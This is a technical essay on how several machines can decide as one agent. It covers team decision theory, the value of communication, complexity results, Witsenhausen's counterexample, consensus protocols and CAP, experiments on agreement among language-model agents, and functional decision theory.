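Later work has widened the conditions. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), local finiteness, one of Radner's technical assumptions, is too restrictive for some applications, and Krainak and colleagues found weaker conditions that cover teams with linear measurements and quadratic costs. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) proves a similar equivalence for some systems that change over time, again assuming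 convexity. Outside such cases, the problem can be hard even for a static team. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general version NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

Whether an engineer can safely let each machine optimise alone depends on the shape of the shared payoff. If the payoff is smooth and concave and the machines adjust continuous quantities, such as power levels or temperatures, optimising separately may work as well as optimising jointly. But when there are several possible conventions and the machines must all use the same one, they can get stuck on a bad one.

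### Decisions without a central belief state

The machines that choose X or Y know everything relevant except each other's choice, but machines in different places usually see different things too. Wentworth discusses this case in *Distributed Decisions*, a sequel to his posts on time and on optimization at a distance, by comparing a person with a company. Roughly speaking, a person's observations all update one model of the world in the brain, and every decision uses that model. In a company, a cashier sees the customers and a marketing editor adjusts an advertisement, but most of what each knows never reaches the other.

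His main example is a group of friends who want to watch a film. One checks Netflix while another looks through their parents' DVDs. The second friend doesn't find the film and doesn't know that anyone has tried Netflix, so they check it too. One person who checked Netflix twice would seem forgetful, but for the friends it may be sensible, because checking again can be quicker than waiting for a reply. No single state of knowledge describes the group, because one that included "not on Netflix" would give no reason to look there again.

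Wentworth's rule for such a system is that each action should maximise expected utility given whatever information is available as an input to that action. In symbols, decision i receives the observation o_i, which is some function f_i of the state of the world W. The action taken on seeing o_i should maximise

E[u(A, W) | f_i(W) = o_i]

where A is the full list of actions and u is the shared utility function. The expectation also covers how the other actions are likely to turn out.

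The short proof in *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*, Wentworth's denser version of the argument, starts from a system that chooses all its rules together to maximise a sum over possible worlds, with each world weighted by its probability. What decision i does on seeing o_i makes no difference in worlds where it would see something else, so those terms can be ignored when choosing that response. The sum of the remaining terms, divided by the probability of seeing o_i, is the conditional expectation above. The system therefore behaves as though each part had updated on its own evidence, even if no part stores any probabilities.

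Philosophers have often asked for more unity than this. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, ask how one set of probabilities could represent a group whose members have the same values but different opinions. They extend an argument about sure losses from individuals to groups. The extended argument supports changing the group's probabilities by conditioning on evidence, as an individual should. Wentworth's system has shared prior probabilities but no shared updated ones, because it conditions separately for each action.

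The friends' second check of Netflix is not always sensible under this rule, because the rule includes expectations about what others have done. Suppose the film is on Netflix with probability 0.5, at a rental shop with probability 0.2, and otherwise unavailable. The second friend has time for one check, nobody else will try the shop, and q is the probability that someone has already tried Netflix. The group finds the film with probability 0.5 if the friend checks Netflix and 0.5q + 0.2 if the friend tries the shop, so Netflix is the better choice only if q is below 0.6. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the friends duplicate their work because neither asks what the other is likely to check, and that they could have split the list.

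Wentworth himself points out the larger limitation. Actions that are optimal together must each be optimal given the others, but there may also be "local optima", where each action is best given the others but the combination is not the best available. Team theory has the same gap. Two machines that both choose Y, for example, satisfy his rule. The proof also makes two assumptions. The first, which he says can be relaxed, is that one action does not affect what another decision observes. The second is that what the system does on seeing one thing has no effect in worlds where it sees another. He suggests FDT for cases that break the second assumption.

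The formula constrains a single decision very little. *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions*, an explanation of Wentworth's proof by another writer, gives the example of someone who always picks the restaurant with the lowest rating, and who might simply like bad food. Several decisions with different inputs are harder to explain this way. Suppose ten copies of a person look for dinner in Berkeley, each with a different source of reviews. If one copy picks the highest-rated restaurant and another picks the lowest-rated, it is hard to find anything about restaurants that they are all maximising. With enough such inconsistencies, no utility function over worlds would fit. The author uses a counting argument to estimate that guaranteeing this would take about 10^125 decisions for an agent uncertain about the whole universe, and suggests that the number would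 be lower for an agent that can observe only a small part.

Most of what one part of a system knows is useless to the others. In Wentworth's example, a cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happens at a particular station on the company's assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station starts to cost 10 cents more per item, the cashier has to charge customers about 10 cents more. A small summary, mostly of money and goods, is enough to link the decisions. Wentworth conceded in the comments that he had not yet said what distinguishes an action from an observation among such summaries, so they don't determine where one decision-maker ends and the next begins.

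### What a message is worth

Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Machines A and B each get an independent signal that matches the bit 80% of the time, and each guesses the bit. The system gets a reward of 10 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise.

If the machines cannot communicate, the best each can do is guess what its own signal indicates. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the system earns 6.4 on average. Now suppose A can send B its signal in one message without penalty. Both machines guess according to that signal, so both are right whenever it is right, and the system earns 8.0 on average. The message therefore adds 1.6 to the average reward, and if the penalty for sending it is larger than that, the machines should stay silent.

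The message helps by making the machines' mistakes coincide. Each guess is still right 80% of the time, but the machines are now wrong together the other 20%, so one machine's mistake never spoils the other's correct guess. A reply from B adds nothing. When the two signals agree, they point to the same guess as before, and when they disagree, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so following A's signal is as good as any other choice.

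Noise on the line reduces the value of the message. If the message arrives reversed with probability e and B follows it, the system earns 8(1 − e). When e is 0.1, this is 0.8 more than the 6.4 the system earns when B uses its own signal, which is half the gain from a noiseless line. When e is 0.2 or more, B does at least as well by ignoring the message and using its own signal.

All these figures assume that someone has chosen the two rules together. Rules chosen separately can do much worse. Suppose B always outputs 1. Then A should always output 1 too, even when its signal is 0, because the system earns nothing unless the guesses match. The same reasoning applies to B, so "always output 1" is person-by-person optimal, and it earns 5. The same problem arises with the channel. If B ignores messages, A gains nothing by sending informative ones, and if A's messages carry no information, B gains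 nothing by using them.

In other cases communication is valuable for the information itself. Suppose the hidden bit is 1 if the two machines' readings differ and 0 if they are the same. The system can bet on the bit, which pays 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or take a safe 6. Either machine betting alone would have an even chance of being right, so it would recommend the safe option. Together the readings determine the bit, so the right decision is to bet. *On the relationship between individual and group decisions* (Sobel, 2014) studies groups like this, whose members have identical preferences but separate signals. Each member recommends an action based on its own signal, and the group then acts on all the signals together. Sobel finds that if the signals are unrestricted, almost any combination of recommendations and group decision is consistent with everyone being rational.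 We therefore can't infer from a vote among the machines what they would do as one agent.

### How hard it is to plan for separate machines

Finding the best rules for machines with different information is much harder than finding the best rule for one machine. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a planning problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size of its description. If a single agent can see the full state of its environment, the problem is in the class P, so the time needed grows at most polynomially. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

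*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) extends the comparison to several agents with a shared reward. In its model, the next state and the reward depend on what all the agents do, and each agent gets its own observations. A local policy specifies what one agent does after each possible sequence of its observations, and a joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given reward within a limited number of steps. For two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can guess and check in exponential time. For three or more agents, it is NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the full state.

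P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the decentralised problem. In the worst case, any algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues start with a standard NEXP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a given set of tile types can fill a huge square grid under rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. They turn this into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's square. If the two squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must satisfy the rules. One corner square must also have a particular tile.

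The agents can be certain of passing only if both hold the same complete legal tiling of the grid in memory. A short description can specify an enormous grid, because a position takes only a few bits to write down. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that fit. A single agent with limited sight has a similar advantage, because it can plan from its present beliefs about the state and forget how it arrived at them. Separate agents have no common belief to plan from, and the value of what A does after one history depends on what B would do after every history B might have had. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state.

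Free communication removes the jump in complexity. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) add messages to a model much like that of Bernstein and colleagues. At each step the agents observe, then exchange messages, then act. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, and the agents all know this and forget nothing. Finding the best plan for the team is NEXP-complete without communication and PSPACE-complete with free communication. Agents that broadcast every observation all have the same information, so one can plan for them as if they were a single agent that sees everything they see.

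The assumptions behind this result are strong. Real messages take time. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time whenever they communicate. Machines must therefore also decide when a message is worth sending. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of agents, tends to send unnecessary messages in a significant range of tasks.

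Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, study restricted classes of the problem, such as tasks in which one agent's actions don't affect another's situation or observations. They find that the complexity ranges from P to NEXP, and for some useful tasks with a definite goal, they give algorithms that find optimal plans in polynomial time. Adding communication does not change the worst-case complexity in any class they consider. This is compatible with Pynadath and Tambe's result because free and instant messages are a special case. Once messages have a cost, choosing when to send them can be as hard as planning without them.

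These complexity results are about a planner who chooses every agent's policy in advance. In effect, the planner's boundary encloses all the machines, but the planner must account for each machine acting on its own information. When machines plan for themselves, even free communication may not be enough. The machines choosing between X and Y already have the same information about the payoffs, so broadcasting their observations would change nothing, and they could go on choosing Y.

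### Messages as actions and as internal steps

A different kind of message would help those machines, one in which A tells B "I will choose X" before either acts. B initially thinks there is a 0.7 chance that A will choose Y, but believes that A does what it announces nine times in ten. After the announcement, B expects 9 from X and 0.6 from Y, so it chooses X. If A can predict this, its best choice after sending the message is also X, and the system earns 10.

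If the boundary encloses only A, the announcement is one of A's actions. CDT evaluates it by intervening on the message. The message's value depends entirely on how B responds, so A needs a model of B. If B's program ignores announcements, the message has no value.

When the boundary encloses both machines, the question of whether A should send the message does not arise, because the message is internal to the agent, like a number a processor passes to its own memory. In the hidden-bit example, the pair is one agent with two sensors and two outputs, and it earns 8.0. The 1.6 is the difference between what this agent earns and what it would earn if its halves could not communicate. That difference comes from the agent's design, not from any choice the agent makes.

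This simplification fails if messages have side effects. Suppose sending the message in the hidden-bit example gains 1.6 but uses battery power worth 2, so sending it is a mistake. A modeller who evaluates the pair by intervening on its two outputs would miss this, just as a modeller who intervened on the overheating machine's output would miss the heat. To account for the battery use, the modeller must treat sending the message as a choice the pair makes, even though the message never leaves the pair.

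Pynadath and Tambe define messages as changing only what agents believe, and "domain-level" actions as changing the state of the world. They acknowledge that the distinction is "sometimes blurry" in practice. For example, when a robot pushes its end of a box, the push moves the box and may also signal to its partner which way to go.

### Signalling through the thing being controlled

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen devised a problem in which two controllers can communicate only through the state of the environment. For a single controller with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, the best rule is linear, meaning that the controller's output is a fixed multiple of its best estimate of the state. Witsenhausen kept these features, added a second controller with different information, and showed that a nonlinear rule can beat every linear one.

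Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, set out the problem as follows. A number X₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Controller 1 sees it exactly and adds a correction U₁. Controller 2 sees the result only through noise V and adds a correction U₂:

X₁ = X₀ + U₁

Y = X₁ + V

X₂ = X₁ + U₂

Both controllers are designed to minimise the average of k²U₁² + X₂². The first term penalises controller 1's corrections, and the second penalises a final number far from zero. Controller 2's actions carry no penalty. If controller 2 could observe X₀, as controller 1 can, the average would be zero, because controller 1 could do nothing and controller 2 could subtract X₀ exactly.

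In an example with k = 0.2, X₀ has a standard deviation of 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If controller 1 does nothing and controller 2 subtracts its best estimate of the number, the average cost is about 0.962. The best linear rules reduce this only to 0.96.

Now let controller 1 move X₀ to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. Controller 2 knows the rule, and the noise is almost never large enough to make 5 look like −5, so controller 2 can work out which of the two numbers it has and subtract it. The final error nearly disappears. Controller 1's corrections cost about 0.404 on average, which is nearly the whole cost. These corrections make the number easy to identify but bring it no closer to zero.

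Neither controller would find this rule by improving its own behaviour alone, because both have to change together. If controller 2 subtracts a fixed multiple of what it sees, controller 1's best response is also linear, because it gains nothing by sending a signal that controller 2 won't decode. If controller 1's rule is linear, X₁ is normally distributed, so controller 2's best response is linear. The best linear pair, with a cost of 0.96, is therefore person-by-person optimal. Each step in the problem looks smooth and convex, as in Radner's theorem, but the team is not static because controller 1's action changes what controller 2 observes.

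In some of these teams, any member whose observations are affected by another's action also has access to that other member's information. Gupta and colleagues describe this condition, and Zhu and Başar report that linear rules are optimal for such teams if the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise normal. Witsenhausen's problem violates the condition, because controller 2 doesn't know X₀. One can rewrite his problem as a static team with fixed observations, but the cost function then has to include the effect of controller 1's signal and may no longer be convex. No formula for the best rules is known even for two controllers. In longer chains, each controller in the middle has to read the signal it receives, then use a single action both to regulate the state and to send a new signal. Zhu and Başar find a case with three controllers that has three separate local optima,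 even when they restrict the signalling controllers to linear rules.

The problem also affects where to draw the boundary. X₁ is the thing being controlled, so it would ordinarily count as environment. But it is also the only link between the controllers, like the shared memory cell that an outside process could read and write. If the boundary encloses only the controllers, they communicate through their environment. If it also encloses X₁, the agent includes what it is trying to control.

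The control theorist John Doyle objected that the difficulty may be artificial, because engineers can often connect controllers with a cable, which Witsenhausen's problem forbids. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) partly supports him, because it finds that linear rules become optimal again when the controllers have a perfect external channel that is extremely fast and has infinite capacity. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) answers that real channels are imperfect. It cites work by Martins showing that when the controllers have a noisy channel, rules that ignore it and signal through the state sometimes beat every linear rule that uses it. For any finite channel capacity, there are versions of the problem in which nonlinear signalling beats linear rules by as large a factor as one likes. Two machines that act on the same object may therefore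 have reason to communicate through it even when a cable connects them, and a list of their network connections would not include the object as a channel.

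## Making many machines act as one: agreement protocols and network failures

A joint decision requires a mechanism that can set all the machines' outputs together. The machines choosing between X and Y had no such mechanism, and neither did Witsenhausen's controllers. Engineers routinely build one for databases and payment systems, because a group of computers that acts as one can keep working after losing some of them.

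### State machine replication

The standard way to make several computers act as one is state machine replication. Lamport sketched it in his 1978 paper on the ordering of events, and Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* gave a general account in 1990. A state machine is a deterministic program that takes requests one at a time, updates its stored state and sometimes produces an output. Engineers run a copy of the program, called a replica, on each computer. Because the program is deterministic, replicas that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order pass through the same states and produce the same outputs.

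Schneider divides the task into two requirements. Agreement means that every working replica receives every request, and order means that every working replica processes the requests in the same sequence.

Even a simple program that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts a motor can violate the determinism condition, because two replicas would read the sensor at slightly different moments, get different values and drift apart. Schneider's remedy is to move the reading into a separate program that sends the value to the replicas as a request. The same remedy should work for a language model that picks its words partly at random, with one machine running the model and sending the resulting text to every replica. But the deliberation would then happen on only one machine, and the others would just keep a common record of the result.

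### One round, step by step

Suppose five replicas of a purchasing program manage a budget of 100. The program approves any purchase it can afford and refuses the rest. Two requests arrive at about the same time, one for servers and one for software licences, each costing 60. Replicas 1, 2 and 3 receive the servers request first, and replicas 4 and 5 receive the licences request first. If each replica handled the requests in the order it received them, three would buy servers and two would buy licences.

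Schneider describes a protocol by which the replicas can settle the order themselves, provided that they fail only by stopping and that the others can detect this:

1. The sender distributes the request through a protocol which ensures that all working replicas receive the same content, even if the sender fails partway.
2. Each replica proposes a number for the request. It takes the largest number it has proposed or accepted so far, drops the fraction, adds 1, and adds a fraction of its own (here 0.1 for replica 1, up to 0.5 for replica 5).
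3. The replicas exchange their proposals, and the largest becomes the request's final number.
4. Each replica waits until no other request it has seen could still receive a lower number.
5. It then runs the program on the request and produces an output.

If every replica has seen both requests before either number is final, the proposals are as follows:

| Request | Replica 1 | Replica 2 | Replica 3 | Replica 4 | Replica 5 | Final number |
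|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Licences | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

All five replicas therefore buy the licences, which leaves 40, and then refuse the servers, even though three of the five had received the servers request first. The protocol does not determine which request came first, and since events on a network have only a partial order, it may be that neither did. The replicas need a common order, but almost any will do. They don't need one for requests that give the same result in either order, such as two purchases that the budget can cover together.

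Something must then combine the five outputs into one. A single vote-counting device would defeat the purpose, because its failure would disable the whole system. If the output goes to another program inside the system, that program can count the votes itself. If it goes to the outside world, the usual solution is to replicate the output devices too. Schneider's example is an aircraft wing flap that has several actuators and is designed to move in whichever direction most of them push it. He writes that whatever combines the outputs in such a case is "not considered part of the computing system".

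### The limit on guaranteed agreement

Schneider's protocol relies on replicas being able to detect that another has stopped. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied agreement without that ability in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. In their model, each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and all processes that decide must choose the same value. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and at most one process stops. But messages can take arbitrarily long, there are no synchronised clocks, and no process can tell a stopped process from a slow one. They proved that if a deterministic protocol never produces conflicting decisions within a run, and can produce either value in different runs, then it has some possible run in which no process ever decides.

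The proof follows undecided states of the system, from which both decisions are still possible. Some starting state must be undecided. Otherwise, there would be two starting states that differ only in one process's input, one always leading to 0 and the other to 1. If that process stopped at once, the remaining processes could run identically in both cases and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that, from any undecided state, some sequence of events delivers any chosen message and leaves the system undecided. Repeating this step delivers every message and keeps every process running, but the system never decides.

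Gilbert and Lynch point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that the endless run can occur without a crash, as long as a crash is possible. They also report that when every working process must decide and there are no timing assumptions, processes can guarantee to settle on at most k different values if and only if at most k − 1 of them crash. A system that might lose one process can therefore guarantee only that its processes will settle on at most two values, while acting as a single agent requires them to settle on one.

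The theorem says that no protocol can guarantee that every run ends, but most runs of a good protocol do. Fischer and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out practical solutions, and they suggest making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring only that processes decide with probability 1. Most practical protocols assume that delays will eventually stay within some limit for long enough to reach a decision. These protocols never produce two different decisions, but they may stall while the network is unreliable.

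### How many replicas a system needs

Suppose a system has n replicas, of which up to f may fail, and nobody can tell a failed replica from a slow one. A replica that waits for more than n − f answers may wait forever, so it must be able to act on n − f answers. Any two groups of n − f replicas share at least n − 2f members. If faulty replicas can only crash, one shared member is enough to stop the groups from reaching different decisions, so n must be at least 2f + 1.

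Replicas with Byzantine faults can behave arbitrarily, so they may tell the two groups different things. At least one member shared by both groups must then be honest, so the overlap must exceed f, and n must be at least 3f + 1. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the same minimum for a network in which messages arrive on time and every replica can reach every other, assuming that a replica cannot prove to others what it has been told. Unforgeable signatures would lower the minimum in that network, but not in one whose delays have no known limit.

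Schneider's numbers are smaller because he counts only the replicas needed to produce a correct output and assumes a protocol has already delivered the same requests to all of them.

| Possible faults | Assumption | Replicas needed | Faults that five replicas survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that others can detect | Requests already agreed | f + 1 | 4 |
| Crashes that look like delays | Delays eventually stay within a limit | 2f + 1 | 2 |
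| Arbitrary behaviour | Requests already agreed | 2f + 1 | 2 |
| Arbitrary behaviour | Replicas must also agree on the requests, without provable messages | 3f + 1 | 1 |

### A network split

Replicas can also lose contact with each other while all of them keep running. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proved that a system cannot then guarantee both consistency and availability. Consistency means that the system responds as though a single computer were handling the requests one at a time. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.

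For the proof, suppose the network splits into two groups and loses every message between them. A user on one side changes a stored value. Because the system is available, it must confirm the change. A user on the other side then asks for the value. The machines there have received the same messages as if the value had never changed, so they return the old value, which a single computer would not have done. The argument still works if every machine has a timer and there is a known limit on how long a message can take. Timers do let a system limit outdated answers to periods when messages are being lost.

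Now suppose the link fails between replicas 1, 2 and 3 of the purchasing program and replicas 4 and 5. The budget is again 100. The request for servers reaches only the group of three, and the request for licences reaches only the group of two.

Under majority rule, a request takes effect only when at least three of the five replicas have recorded it. Any two majorities of five share a member, so two groups can never both continue. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a protocol that works roughly this way, with an elected leader that adds requests to a common log. While the link is down, the group of three replicas buys the servers and has 40 left, and the other two wait. When the link returns, the two copy the log and refuse the licences. Majority rule reduces availability, since anyone who can reach only replicas 4 and 5 gets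 no decision.

The majority rule can also stop every group from acting, as it does when the network splits five replicas into groups of two, two and one. If the engineers want protection against one replica that behaves arbitrarily, a group needs four members to act, so even a group of three must wait.

Suppose instead that both sides keep acting. The three buy the servers and the two buy the licences. Each side's record shows 40 remaining, but together they have spent 120 out of 100. A single copy of the program would not do this, because it would refuse whichever request came second. Each side has followed the program correctly on the requests it received, and both share the same history from before the split, so there are now two candidates for being the agent that existed then. Without majority rule, having more machines gives one side no special authority.

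Gilbert and Lynch describe a compromise in which machines may return old values during a network split but must catch up within a fixed time after messages start to arrive again. This is acceptable for a web page or a stored number, but catching up cannot undo a purchase made during the split.

### Measured agreement among AI agents

Groups of AI agents usually try to agree by talking, without a replication protocol underneath. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with Qwen3 language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. The group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those starting numbers and vote to stop, and the agents had no reason to prefer any number over another. In 600 runs with no saboteurs, 41.6% succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the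 smaller in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%.

Most failures were timeouts, and few groups settled on a bad value. Practical protocols also fail this way when the network is unreliable, but here every message arrived on time. Merely mentioning in the prompt that saboteurs might exist lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and a varying number of saboteurs. The honest agents often failed to agree even when the saboteurs were well below the limit of one third. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists but not that a language model will follow it. The researchers then added a filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees them. Agreement rose from 10% to 100%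 in one set of ten trials with two saboteurs. It also rose from 60% to 100% in another set with no saboteurs, so part of the difficulty came from how the models responded to each other. The saboteurs pushed towards extreme values and did not know about the filter, so subtler ones might get past it.

More capable models do better, but not uniformly. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models staffing problems in which each agent held one private fact. Gao counted a run as a joint success if the group's median answer was within one worker of the correct number for every role and the members' answers were within one worker of each other. Groups of four agents succeeded in 220 of 240 runs when they shared explanations, but in 8 of 240 when they shared only their numbers.

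A harder version gave six agents facts that included a duplicated contract and a cancelled one. When the agents shared explanations, 92 of 240 runs succeeded, ranging from 2 of 40 for one model to all 40 for another. In another 72 runs, the median was accurate but the agents still disagreed. They weren't failing to follow instructions, since nobody had told them to agree, but these groups had a sensible collective answer only because the experiment took the median. When agents shared only numbers, 37 runs ended in agreement on a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't show that a group has used what its members know.

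### Which outputs and options belong to the whole

The literature on replication does not cover which decision theory the machines should use, or when they form one agent. Researchers who study agency have so far used little of this literature. When a commenter on *Distributed Decisions* asked whether distributed systems theory could help, Wentworth replied that existing work may hint at powerful ideas nobody has yet discovered, but that most researchers probably needn't pursue them. Applying the engineering results to decision theory therefore requires inference.

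When replica 4 computes "buy the licences" during the split, the system has not bought anything. Under majority rule, that output becomes the system's action only once three replicas have recorded the request. This suggests that the settled output is a better candidate for the action node than any single machine's output. The settled output may not be located in any of the machines. In Schneider's aircraft, for example, the flap itself combines their outputs. As with the tray on its shelf, anyone intervening on the settled output would still have to specify which machines change and how.

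The available actions also depend on the network. Before the split, the system can buy the licences. During the split, replicas 4 and 5 cannot buy them or find out whether the other three have crashed or are still buying things. Even before the split, no single replica directly controls the purchase. Each can only propose it, with some probability that the proposal will take effect in time. A decision procedure for the whole system would need to model that probability.

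The protocol also helps determine how many agents there are. The five machines, their program and the broken link are the same in both versions of the split, but there is one candidate for being the agent with majority rule and two without it. A description of the hardware and the purchasing program alone would not be enough to identify the agent. Anand and Pappas's filter is a loose parallel because, without changing the models, it turned a group that rarely agreed into one that nearly always did.

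Wentworth's account of agency, however, gives a reason not to count two agents every time two records differ. Under his rule, each part acts on its own information, yet he calls the whole group a "distributed Bayesian agent". Suppose the engineers give each replica an allowance of 20 in advance. After the split, the group of three can spend up to 60 and the group of two up to 40. The group of three buys the servers, the group of two refuses the licences, and the total stays within 100 although the groups cannot communicate. Their records differ, but each group's behaviour allows for what the other might do, which is not true in the version where they overspend.

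Commenting on Wentworth's post on time, Maxwell Clarke similarly suggested that minds might be understood in terms of rules that replicas can maintain while they are out of sync. Clarke thought it important for approaches to AI alignment to work when replicas are in this state. Clarke did not develop the idea into a criterion for counting agents.

### When one replica's output makes no difference

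Voting has odd effects on the decisions of individual machines. Suppose the system receives a reward of 10 if at least three of its five replicas produce the right output. Each replica can work out the answer at a penalty of 0.01, and it will then be right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. If it stays idle, its output is always wrong.

If replica 1 expects the other four to work, its output matters only when exactly two of them are right. That has probability 6 × 0.99² × 0.01², or about 0.0006. Working therefore adds about 0.006 to the expected earnings but costs 0.01, so CDT applied to this one machine recommends staying idle.

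That advice is correct for one replica. The system earns about 9.954 on average if four replicas work and one stays idle, and 9.950 if all five work. But five deterministic copies of the same program, with the same beliefs and inputs, cannot divide the roles this way. If one stays idle, they all do, and the system earns nothing.

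## The program as the decision-maker

Treating the program as the decision-maker solves the problem of the five voting replicas. The program can only make them all work or all stay idle, and the system earns more if they all work.

If an agent chooses the output of its program, the choice takes effect wherever that program runs. The physical boundary between agent and environment then seems unnecessary, because nobody has to decide beforehand whether five machines are one agent or five. But this approach still requires knowing which machines run the program and explaining what it would mean for a fixed program to have a different output.

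### Intervening on a program's output

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the do operator of CDT but applies it to a different variable. Yudkowsky and Soares give this formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is its graph, and the observation x and value V are the same as in the formulas for EDT and CDT. On the left of the formula, FDT(P, G, x) is the recommended action. Inside the do operator, it is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the result of running this calculation on these inputs. The agent can include this variable without knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

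CDT intervenes on ACT, the variable for the behaviour of one body or machine, and conditions on the observation. FDT intervenes on the output of the decision procedure. The observation is part of that variable's name, so a different observation means intervening on a different variable. At the tray, if both machines run the same program on the same readings, FDT compares 2 for lifting with 1 for holding, and machine A's estimate of how likely B is to lift does not affect the comparison.

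The graph G has to include arrows that are not causal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows. In their terms, both calculators "subjunctively depend" on the function they compute. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of this relation. Coincidental similarities don't count, because if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the theory in a philosophy journal, with new counterexamples to EDT and CDT.

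### A Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

The payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents were 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 against 0 if only one defects. Let p be the probability that one agent assigns to the other cooperating. CDT holds p fixed while it varies the agent's own action:

- Cooperating is worth 2p.
- Defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

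Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both agents defect and each gets 1. A program-level decision compares only the two outcomes that can occur. Each agent gets 2 if the program outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so the program outputs "cooperate".

Many decision theorists accept that defecting is rational here, because it gives an agent a better outcome whatever the other agent does. Soares and Fallenstein reply that one copy cannot defect while the other cooperates. They grant that CDT gives the right advice to someone who can edit one copy's code after the copying and before it acts, since that copy would do better by defecting. But someone writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate. The two pieces of advice are compatible because the first is about changing one machine and the second is about changing both. The dispute is over which change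 a copy should imagine while it deliberates.

The dilemma also depends on the copies' goals. Suppose each machine's goal is to maximize the sum of the two payoffs, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is then worth 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so cooperating is the better choice for each machine, even under CDT. The conflict arises only if each goal refers to "this machine", which means a different machine in each copy. An engineer can remove the conflict by writing the goal in terms of the whole system.

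*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) uses this point against FDT. In its version, two clones each serve 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 10 years. A clone that cares equally about both sentences never does worse by staying silent. Schwarz says that, to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. This would remove many conflicts between copies, but machines with a common goal can still get stuck on a bad convention, as the pair choosing between X and Y did. Deciding at the program level would lead both machines to X.

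### The world as a program that calls the agent

FDT developed from ideas discussed online for several years. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. He imagines an AI with source code S that has received an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. He asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X.

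The most direct consequence of S returning Y on input X is that any program that calls S with X receives Y. The choice also has what Dai calls logical consequences. It affects programs containing a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, returns only the first bit of it, or agrees with S on some inputs. Dai treats the physical universe as one large program with S embedded in it. The agent usually doesn't know which program that is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over how they run. It picks the output with the highest expected utility, using an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to estimate how each output would affect the candidate programs.

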